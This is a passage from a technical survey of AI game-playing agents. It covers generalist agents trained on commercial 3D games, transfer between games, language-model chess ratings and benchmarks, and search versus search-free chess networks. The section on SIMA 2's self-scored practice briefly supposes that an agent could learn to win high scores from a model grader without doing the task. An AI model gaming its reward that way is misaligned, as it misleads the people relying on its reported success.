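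Offline reinforcement learning goes further. It works from recordings, as imitation does, but learns which actions lead to reward instead of which actions the player took. The usual method, Q-learning, estimates the value Q of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ · (highest Q available in the next situation)

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose one recorded player handles the opening of a level well and then dies, while another plays the opening badly but finishes well. If both pass through the same situation in the middle, Q-learning can combine the good opening with the good finish, even though no recorded player did both.

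The network may overestimate the value of an action that no recording contains, and because the formula takes the highest value, the error spreads back to earlier situations. Online learners correct such errors by trying the action, but an offline learner can't, so researchers add a penalty that lowers the values of actions the data do not support.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) applied offline Q-learning to 40 Atari games in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*. The recorded play averaged 51 per cent of human performance, but a single network trained on it came close to human level. Its advantage over return-conditioned imitation, the method of Lee and colleagues, was larger when the data were poor, as one would expect, since poor data contain few good episodes to imitate. Larger networks performed better. The main comparison was between methods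 for training on many games, so it provides little evidence of how much sharing a network reduced performance on each game.

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) returned to plain imitation in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some*, an open project in the style of Gato. Their network learned 157 control tasks from specialists and averaged about 66 per cent of their scores. It reached 99 per cent on BabyAI but only 14 per cent on the 57 Atari games. The researchers also trained the network to predict the next observation, which Gato's mask rules out, and found that giving this extra task a small weight helped, while a large weight hurt performance.

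### Networks trained across commercial games

Atari games have simple graphics and at most 18 possible actions. Developers have since trained networks on modern 3D games, which an agent plays as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. These shared controls let one network learn from recordings of any game without a separate set of actions for each.

The SIMA Team (2025) built *SIMA 2* from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general model from Google. The team trained it first on human play in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. *Game-TARS* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed laboratory, describes a similar agent trained on over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of recorded play. *NitroGen* (2026) uses plain imitation at scale, learning from players' actions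 extracted automatically from 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos.

In Game-TARS's data, over 90 per cent of actions repeat the previous one, because a player who walks forward, for example, holds down the same key for many frames. A network can predict these repeats almost perfectly by copying its last action, but it learns little about when to change. ByteDance therefore weighted the k-th consecutive occurrence of an action by (1/2)^(k−1) in the loss, so the first frame counts 1, the second ½ and the third ¼. The total weight stays below 2 however long the player holds the key.

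*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents the newest of these agents, along with its weights and training data. The previous agent, described in *Lumine* (2025), could complete missions that lasted for hours, while Lumine 2 finishes the main stories of whole games. Speed is also less of a problem than it was for Gato, since Lumine 2 plays in real time on a single consumer graphics card that it shares with the game.

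| Agent | Training games | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | 7, plus 3 research environments | Short instructed tasks, against SIMA 1 and people | About twice SIMA 1's success rate, and close to people's |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours of play | Minecraft tasks, against earlier expert models | About twice their success rate |
| NitroGen | More than 1,000 | New games, against a network trained from scratch | Up to 52 per cent better |
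| Lumine 2 | 134 | Finishing whole games | *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours |

None of these results directly shows that training on many games makes an agent better at one of them. Game-TARS beat models built for Minecraft, but it also had far more training data. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, its keyboard-and-mouse controls gave no advantage over an older scheme in which the agent acts on the elements of a screen. The shared control format helped because it let ByteDance gather much more data.

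NitroGen provides the cleanest test because it compares two copies of one network on the same new game, only one of them previously trained on other games. However, the 52 per cent gain is relative and is the best case. If the copy trained from scratch succeeded at 40 per cent of tasks, the other would succeed at about 61 per cent, not 92.

In its most striking result, Lumine 2 finished the story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was absent from its training data. The expansion shares its controls and much of its appearance with the original game, so it was less unfamiliar than an entirely new game would be. Lumine 2 also made progress in unseen games, including *Honkai: Star Rail*. Zou reports that basic control is no longer the main obstacle, and that the recurring failures now come from weaknesses in memory and in learning during play.

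SIMA 2 is well short of mastery in games it has not seen, but so are people at first. The team tested it on the Viking survival game *ASKA* and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, where it completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who were new to the games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32 per cent of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19 per cent of a sample from Minecraft. They improve within two or three tasks, though, so comparing SIMA 2 with their first attempts makes it look better than a comparison with their later ones would.

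Game training made the general model better at games but worse at other tasks. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent. Newer general models can get much further by writing programs. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four Gemini 4 agents defeated the game's final boss this way. After game training, SIMA 2 scored 8 per cent lower than the untuned model in coding, 15 per cent lower in mathematics and nearly 20 per cent lower in science. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but losing nearly a fifth of the science score is more than minor, and it happened even though the team mixed ordinary training data in with the games to prevent such losses.

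### Further practice

The most direct way past the imitation ceiling is to let the agent play. It then meets the results of its own mistakes, and its reward depends on success and not on resemblance to an expert. *Player-1* (2026) measures the effect on 300 Minecraft tasks, for two sizes of general model:

| Model | Before game training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
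| 35 billion weights | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

Imitation barely helped the smaller model, but reinforcement learning more than tripled its success rate and brought it almost level with the larger one. Both did much better than the best rival system, which had a success rate of 23.3 per cent. The models trained with reinforcement learning also improved at shooting and browser games that were not part of that training, so some of what they learned in Minecraft carried over to other games.

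To practice, an agent needs tasks and a way to score its attempts. Atari games have a built-in score, but an open-world game such as *ASKA* doesn't award points for gathering berries. The SIMA Team used one copy of Gemini to propose tasks that seem achievable from the current situation, and another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, it improved with each round until it scored above 50 on all of them, and on some it outscored the human recordings used for reference.

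This resembles AlphaZero's training loop, except that Gemini's scores are estimates, while AlphaZero's come from the rules of the game. The team calibrated Gemini's scores against a small set of human preferences, and an agent that trains on them long enough may learn to get high scores from Gemini without doing the task.

### When one task helps another

DeepMind's earlier paper on SIMA 1, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), compares one agent trained on many games with a set of agents trained on one game each. The shared agent did 67 per cent better on average, which is good evidence that human recordings of one 3D game can help an agent play another. But the single-game agents also learned by imitation, and they had fewer recordings to learn from. Specialists like AlphaZero can generate as many games as they need for practice, so they have much less to gain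 from data on other games.

Skills learned in one game transfer better to similar games. *GameWAM* (2026) tested a network trained on Minecraft, unchanged, in VoxeLibre, a separate game that also has a world made of blocks. Some of its basic skills carried over. GameWAM's developers left out tasks involving menus, which differ too much between the two games, and they warn against reading the result as evidence of broad transfer. Kaneko (2026), in the Japanese news article *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, reports that an AI trained on 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not become better at less similar games. Minecraft includes building, fighting, farming and exploring, but training on that variety apparently does not replace training on many different games.

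*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) tests which skills interfere with each other. The researchers divided their training games into combat, traversal (running and jumping across a landscape) and dodging. They trained seven copies of a small model, one on each possible combination of these categories, and tested every copy on one new game of each kind. Copies that had never trained on combat scored zero in the shooting game, and copies without the relevant training did hardly better than random play in the other two.

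Adding traversal data made the models worse at the dodging game. They kept moving forward, as they had learned to do on obstacle courses, and fell sooner. Adding combat data reduced dodging's share of the fixed training budget by the same amount but caused no such drop, so the problem was the habit learned from traversal rather than having less dodging data. Each copy played only ten rounds per game, so the exact scores are uncertain.

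*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which presents an agent for Minecraft, argues that networks trained on many games often lose precision and become less reliable over long tasks. Lumine 2 has since finished stories that take a full day of play, which weakens the claim about long tasks. The claim about precision is harder to judge because most of these agents have been compared with people, older agents or untrained copies of themselves, not with the best specialist that could be built for the same game.

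One response to interference is to train specialists separately and then merge them. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) compares this with joint training for a simulated robot hand that handles ten objects. Ten specialists practised for 1,000 rounds each, and one network then learned from their successful attempts and succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time. A single network that practised with all ten objects together for 10,000 rounds reached 56.0 per cent in training. The total practice was the same, so separating the objects during learning seems to have helped.

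The merged network was still 26 points below its specialist teachers, partly because they could read the exact state of the simulation while it had only the sensor data a real robot would have. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) applies the same idea to video games, merging teachers from several games into one policy and testing it on games that none of them had trained on. In both projects, as with Gato, developers have to train the specialists before building the generalist.

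## How well language models play chess

The best general language models now play chess about as well as strong club players. Specialist engines are still far ahead, although the gap has shrunk greatly since early 2025. Estimates of the gap depend on the test. For example, published ratings for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro range from 1149 to 2201.

### Two ways of choosing a move

A language model can choose a chess move by continuing a game record. The user supplies the moves so far in standard chess notation and takes the model's next few tokens as its move. The model writes no analysis and must work out the position from the list of moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compares this to playing blindfold. With a suitable prompt, the early ChatGPT played at about 1000 Elo and made legal moves for 20 to 30 moves before its play tended to break down.

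A language model predicts likely moves, and in a game between beginners those include blunders. Some users therefore put the name of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at the top of the game record, hoping to get moves like his. Lee and colleagues used the same principle to steer their Atari network towards playing like high scorers.

Alternatively, the model can reason in text about a described position. Tests usually describe the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board row by row, using letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. After White advances the king's pawn two squares, the pawn's row is written "4P3", meaning four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. FEN saves the model from replaying the game, but it doesn't show the board's geometry directly. Vertically adjacent squares are in different parts of the string,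 and the number of characters between them varies with the position, so the model has to work out the geometry before it can tell what a bishop attacks.

A reasoning model, which developers train to write out its working before it answers, can compare moves in words. This is a very slow kind of search. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, found that the analyses written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered about 24 half-moves (single turns by one player) per position. The model may consider more in its hidden working, but Stockfish can examine hundreds of millions of positions per second.

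### What the harness supplies

The designer of a harness decides how much help the model gets. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) let models use three commands: show the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. The harness kept no record of earlier moves, so the model chose each move from the current position alone. A model lost the game if it used ten exchanges without moving or failed three times in a row to give a valid command.

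In these tests, each model first played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On average, 15 reasoning models won 45 per cent of their games, while 29 models without reasoning won 0.7 per cent. White wins about 10 per cent of games between two random players, so the models without reasoning were apparently worse than a random player at delivering checkmate. They were rarely checkmated, but they lost 72 per cent of their games through invalid moves or commands, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves at every turn.

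*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a blog post on Lichess, argues that bad prompting is the main reason language models play terribly. Its author built a harness that adds memory and enforces legal moves. But a model can follow the rules and still play aimlessly. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, GPT-4o never lost through an invalid move or command, yet it drew 90 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Most of its games ran close to the limit of 100 moves a side.

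Some tests give the model less help. The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* supplies the position in FEN notation and as a text diagram, the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning, but doesn't list the legal moves. A model may retry after its first illegal move but forfeits the game on its second, as under FIDE's rules.

Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal under such a rule. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a legal move on 99.5 per cent of first attempts. If its errors were spread evenly, it would make two or more illegal attempts in about 2 per cent of 40-move games. GPT-5.5, released in April, manages 97.2 per cent, and on the same assumption would make two or more illegal attempts in 31 per cent of games. This helps explain its rating of 378 on the leaderboard, where a player that chooses legal moves at random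 has 400.

It is less clear whether illegal moves show that a model has lost track of the board. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that the language model Claude wrote about the benchmark of that name, argues that they do. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time without a list of them and 73 per cent with one. But a model with the list only has to copy a move from it, and Claude Opus still failed more than a quarter of the time, so at least some of those failures must have another cause, such as not following instructions. The 8 per cent figure is also strange, because most versions of Claude Opus make legal first attempts more than 90 per cent of the time on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, also without a list.

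### From GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model made to continue text rather than converse. Slatton (2023) reported that it played at a rating of around 1800. It beat Stockfish's level 4, which Slatton put at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, at 2000. Even when given a description of the board and room to reason, GPT-4, a chat model, lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. Mathieu Acher's later study, *Debunking the Chessboard*, used hundreds of games between GPT models and engines, and is probably the source of the 1750 rating that later papers give for the instruct model.

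Slatton also reported that the model never attempted an illegal move. In a larger sample of 118 games on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 99.6 per cent of its first attempts were legal. At that rate, about one in seven 40-move games would contain an illegal attempt. The model's rating there is 1643.

Later chat models, though otherwise stronger, played much worse chess. Slatton attributed this to damage from training on human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. That fits the results, but the models' training data may also have contained different numbers of chess games. A chat prompt also looks much less like a page of chess games than a bare record of moves does.

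Reasoning models regained chess ability by working from a description of the position. Google's arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout tournament for eight models, and OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. The Spectator's *LLM chess* found the play poor, but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, which was an improvement on the previous generation of models. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a blogger played against the major models, and only o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished a game without hallucinating.

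Kolasani and colleagues measured the strength of the better reasoning models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable levels. Its weakest level plays at about 250 on the scale of the server Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. To rate a model, they searched for the value R at which the Elo formula predicts the score the model actually achieved:

Σ (actual score in game i − expected score at rating R in game i) = 0

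With reasoning effort set to low, o3 had a rating of 758, the highest in the study but only slightly above the average for human players.

The project's leaderboard has changed quickly since then. According to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in April 2026 with 1511 points, more than 400 above the previous leader, GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had 1532 points in May, practically level with Gemini.

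### The distance to the engines

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues compared general models with a specialist on the same rating scale. Each general model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines whose known ratings ranged from 1978 to 2865. Every game began from one of two common openings. The harness gave the models the current position in FEN and the earlier positions, and the models ran at high reasoning effort. The ratings are anchored to Lichess, so they can be roughly compared with those of people who play fast games there.

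| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Queen is the team's own chess model, a small language model that reads the internal calculations of a Leela network. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is 786 points below the Leela network. In the Elo formula this gives Leela an expected score of

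1 / (1 + 10^(−786/400)) = 0.989

Gemini would therefore be expected to score about one point in a hundred games against an engine playing without search. The median grandmaster, rated 529 points above Gemini, would be expected to score about 95 per cent against Gemini.

These ratings are imprecise because each model played only 32 games. A single game against a frontier model often costs more than $15, and the team could not afford more. A rating of 2201 against these opponents corresponds to a score of about 10 out of 32, and the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives it a margin of error of about 175 rating points either way. The tests therefore do not establish that Gemini is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated only 130 points lower. The Leela network's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

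Bhaskar and colleagues weakened Stockfish by limiting the number of positions it could examine before each move. Its rating was 2085 with 100 positions, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. Gemini's strength falls between the first two settings. With 3,000 positions, Stockfish's expected score against Gemini is about 97.5 per cent. At its top speed of 500 million positions a second, Stockfish can examine that many in six millionths of a second.

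### One model, four ratings

The same general models get very different ratings on other tests. The last two rows of this table show results at high reasoning effort.

| Test | Scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChessBench* | Its own | 1149 | 1119 | – |
| *LLM Chess Leaderboard* | Chess.com | 1511 | 1532 | – |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | Lichess, slow games | 2178 | 378 | 1587 |
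| Bhaskar and colleagues | Lichess | 2201 | – | 2071 |

Some of the variation comes from differences between rating scales, which are not interchangeable, as *LLM Chess Leaderboard* also notes. The Lichess-scale leaderboard estimates that Gemini's rating of 2178 equals about 2040 on the FIDE scale. Ratings on two servers can therefore differ by a few hundred points even when playing strength is the same.

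The scales cannot explain the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, however. The two Lichess-anchored tests give Gemini ratings within 23 points of each other, but their ratings for Sol are 484 points apart, too large a gap to attribute to the small number of games. Bhaskar and colleagues' prompt calls for a detailed analysis, a line of best play and several promising alternatives, whereas the leaderboard's prompt calls for a single move. Their games also start from openings that appear in many published games, so the model reaches unfamiliar positions a little later. Either difference might favour Sol, but finding out would require a test that changed one at a time.

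Illegal moves probably contribute to Gemini's low rating on ChessBench. The benchmark's "coherence" score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini scored 0.810. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 81 per cent of its games had no illegal moves, and it lost at most 19 per cent because of them.

Such forfeits lower a rating more when the opponents are weaker. If a model forfeits 19 per cent of its games and scores 50 per cent overall, it must have scored about 62 per cent in the games it completed, so the forfeits lower its rating by about 80 points. If the opponents are 800 points weaker than the model, it would score 99 per cent without forfeits but only 80 per cent with them. A score of 80 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so the forfeits lower its rating by about 560 points. If ChessBench's opponents were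 mostly weak, a model of Gemini's strength on the Lichess scale could end up with a rating not far from 1149.

In *ChessBench*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules least often, with the highest coherence of any model (0.915), but its rating is 120 points below Gemini's. These results are evidence against the paper's view that models play badly because they lose track of the board. The quality of their legal moves must matter too.

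### Single positions

Testing models on single positions avoids forfeits and the need to choose opponents. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with one best move. To produce them, a program plays six random moves for each side and lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. The program then uses Stockfish at full strength to find positions where the player missed the only best move, and discards those where the answer is an obvious capture. Because the positions are new, a model cannot have memorised the solutions.

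A model receives the FEN and may write up to a million tokens before it submits a move. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the puzzles. Five human players each tried a sample of 20:

| Player's rating | Scale | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | US Chess | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2265 | US Chess | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2035 | US Chess | 75% | Not reported |
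| 2000 | Chess.com | 40% | 6.8 |
| 1700 | US Chess | 47% | 6.5 |

The comparison is rough because each puzzle is worth five points, which may be why the player rated 2265 did worse than the one rated 2035. The sample was also harder than the full set, and AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on it. Even so, the best model of late 2025 did no better than the weakest of these five people and much worse than the strongest two.

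Epoch released a second version in October 2026, after an outside audit found faults in how it ran the tests. Several configurations of Claude had often used up their tokens without giving an answer, and Epoch had marked these attempts wrong. The new harness prompts a model to continue if its response is cut off, and requires a move when its token budget runs out. Scores on the two versions are broadly similar but not exactly comparable, so the 40 per cent figure applies only to the 2025 models on the older version.

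Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. They counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected win rate by at least 10 per cent, according to Stockfish. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 89 per cent of the positions and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87 per cent. Queen, which plays close to grandmaster level, did so in 97 per cent.

The small gap between these percentages matters because a game requires dozens of moves. Over 40 moves, a player makes four or five mistakes at Gemini's rate and about one at Queen's. A strong opponent needs only one or two mistakes to win. This partly explains why a model can find good moves in most positions, explain them fluently and still lose nearly every game to an engine.

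A single score, such as a rating, also does not show what kind of knowledge a model lacks. *ChessQA* criticises earlier tests of language models as ad hoc and narrow, and divides chess understanding into five categories. This division can distinguish a model that misreads the board from one that reads it correctly but chooses a bad move.

### The newest models and the rate of progress

The Lichess-scale leaderboard includes models released up to November 2026. It gives the clearest record of their progress because it rates old and new models on one scale. The table lists the models by release date and shows the reasoning effort used for those that offer a choice.

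| Model | Released | Rating | 95 per cent range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
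| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the list. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is not on it, so the latest OpenAI rating is for the previous generation. A model can rate below the random player because the scale has no minimum and a model that keeps making illegal moves forfeits games that a random player would not lose.

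The ratings at the top may be somewhat too high. The strongest fixed opponent is Eubos, a conventional engine rated 2357, which the leaderboard's author added to measure the best models more accurately. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. A player rated 2243 should score about a third of the points against it, so this record is surprising unless most of the games were against much weaker models. The author also expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

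How fast the models have improved depends on the starting point. Among reasoning models, the top rating rose from 148 to 2178 in the 14 months between the releases of o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was stronger than any other model on the list released before November 2025. Measured from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the top rating for a general model has risen 600 points in a little over three years.

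Kolasani and colleagues' project, which used different opponents and a different harness, recorded a similar pace of improvement over part of that period. Its ratings rose by about 750 points from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, released ten months later, compared with about 840 on the Lichess-scale leaderboard. The 750-point gain may be inflated because the project ran o3 at a low reasoning effort. Still, the similar results make it unlikely that the gain comes from a peculiarity of one test.

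Progress among the strongest models has been much slower since February 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each rating has a margin of error of about 200 points, so it may not be stronger. At that pace, closing a gap like the 786 points Bhaskar and colleagues measured would take years, whereas at the 2025 pace it would take less than a year. Nine months and a few dozen games are too little evidence to choose between these projections.

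The other laboratories are still gaining on Google. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the best rating among OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 1587 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 1996 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 lost all four of its games, while Fable 5.2, released two months later, won four, drew three and lost four. The cost per game has also fallen, from $3.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 35 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon.

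## Can a network do without search?

A network can play fast chess at grandmaster level against people without searching before each move. But its training depends on extensive search by another program, and it still loses heavily to engines. AlphaZero's network, Leela's and a chess-trained language model all became much stronger when researchers added search. Language models can also search by writing out lines of play, but this is extremely slow.

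### Learning the answers of a search

Amortised planning means training a network to immediately give the answer that search would have found. The developers run the searches during training, and the network uses what it learned in every later game. AlphaZero's network learns from search in this way, but AlphaZero also searches before each move.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without that second search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. This would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

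Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted each score to a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn, for example, becomes 59 per cent. The team divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer to predict the right bin for a given position and move. To play a game, the program uses the network to estimate the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value.

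The largest network had 270 million weights, about a quarter as many as Gato. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Little more than 1 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network must have learned something that applies to new positions.

Scores were much better training data than moves. In a smaller experiment with 40 million examples for each network, those trained on Stockfish's scores were about 250 Elo points stronger than one trained only on its preferred move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the preferred move carries too little information, because it doesn't show how good the alternatives were. Gato's recordings of expert actions have the same limitation.

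### Strong against people, weaker against engines

The 270-million-weight network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299, while the Stockfish setup that had labelled its training data reached 2713. The network's 2895 can't be compared with Stockfish's 2713 because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. In a tournament that included both, Stockfish finished 412 rating points ahead, a gap at which the network's expected score is between eight and nine points in a hundred games.

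Even the teacher was playing below its strength, because it had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones that a normal search would soon have dropped. When Stockfish had about the same total time per position but could divide it freely among the moves, it rated 2935 in the tournament, 636 points above the network.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network did better against people than against engines. People often resign lost positions, whereas engines play on and give the network more chances to go wrong. The two groups' ratings may also not be directly comparable, since most people on Lichess rarely play engines. Engines also exploit tactical mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games described an aggressive style, with sacrifices that set people difficult problems but did not always work against best play. When the network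 lost to an engine, they usually traced the loss to a single tactical blunder.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Every forced checkmate, and any advantage of more than about 13 pawns, falls into the top bin, so a mate in three looks the same as a mate in five. The network could therefore keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gave all five a winning chance above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The 2895 rating thus includes a little help from a search engine, but only in positions the network was already winning.

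Another weakness came from the input, which describes the current position but not the earlier ones. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network cannot detect when this is about to happen. The team's program checks whether the next move would complete a repetition, but the network cannot plan to avoid one.

Making the network larger helped less and less. Growing it from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points in the tournament, and then doubling its size added 40. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a still larger network would catch Stockfish. They acknowledge that Leela's developers have built networks of similar size that play better with less computation, thanks to design choices specific to chess.

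Ordinary language models can learn from the same data. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* trained a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights on positions from this collection, using Stockfish's best move as the answer. The model chose that move about 0.6 per cent of the time before training and about 58 per cent afterwards, when its rating was about 2630. A model trained only on lists of moves matched Stockfish's choice in only 40 per cent of positions, probably because it had to reconstruct the board first.

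The Llama result comes from a single training run of about three weeks, and the prompt listed the legal moves. The rating is based on games against weakened levels of Stockfish, so it does not show that Llama is stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' network, which was rated 2299 against different programs. The result does show that a standard language-model design can learn to play chess very well. General models must therefore play poorly for other reasons, and an obvious candidate is that their training includes too little high-quality chess.

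### The same network with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela in their tournament in several forms. One played the move the network gave the highest probability. Another tried each legal move and used the network's value function to choose the best resulting position. The full programs ran 400 tree-search simulations per move.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value after one move | 400 simulations |
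|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The results in the middle column come from a search one move deep, so "without search" is a matter of degree. Compared with playing the most probable move, the full search added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. These gains are much smaller than the 2,130 points that search added to AlphaGo Zero at Go, but even a 566-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 96 per cent.

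Leaving out search did not save much time either. On the same type of chip, Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with 400 simulations, and the large transformer took 57 milliseconds without search. A small, fast network that searches can therefore use computing power better than a large one that doesn't.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without an outside search may still do something like searching in its own calculations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a Leela network with 109 million weights. Leela's design makes such evidence easier to look for, because the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board.

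The team chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They altered each puzzle's position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the altered position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the values for that square must have held information it needed.

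The square where the player's *following* move would land was unusually important. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in one of the later layers was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the remaining squares, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 per cent. A simple classifier could also identify the landing square of the following move from the network's internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

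This is good evidence that the network considers a future move when it chooses the present one. But Jenner and colleagues studied only hard puzzles that the network had solved, and followed one line of play in each, so their tests could not show whether it compares several lines, as a real search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, but the signal was weak at the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit.

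The network likely has a fixed limit because its 15 layers perform the same amount of calculation in every position, whether the right move is obvious or depends on a long sequence of sacrifices. A search program can keep calculating for as long as its clock allows.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer of its network. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a worse one. The right move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the move that replaced it was usually a quiet one.

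The team suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions in one large set of puzzles. The preference probably helps in ordinary positions, where most sacrifices are bad, but in many puzzles a sacrifice is the right move.

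Search corrects this kind of mistake. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela had chosen, so trying both moves and comparing the results would have shown which was better. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, the right move received 93 per cent of the visits on average. The network already had most of the knowledge it needed, and search applied that knowledge to the relevant positions.

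### Two ways for a language model to search

If search helps Leela, it might also help a language model. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding it. The researchers' model has 2.7 billion weights and the same basic design as Google's Gemini, but they trained it only on text about chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex, so it is a specialist and can't hold a conversation.

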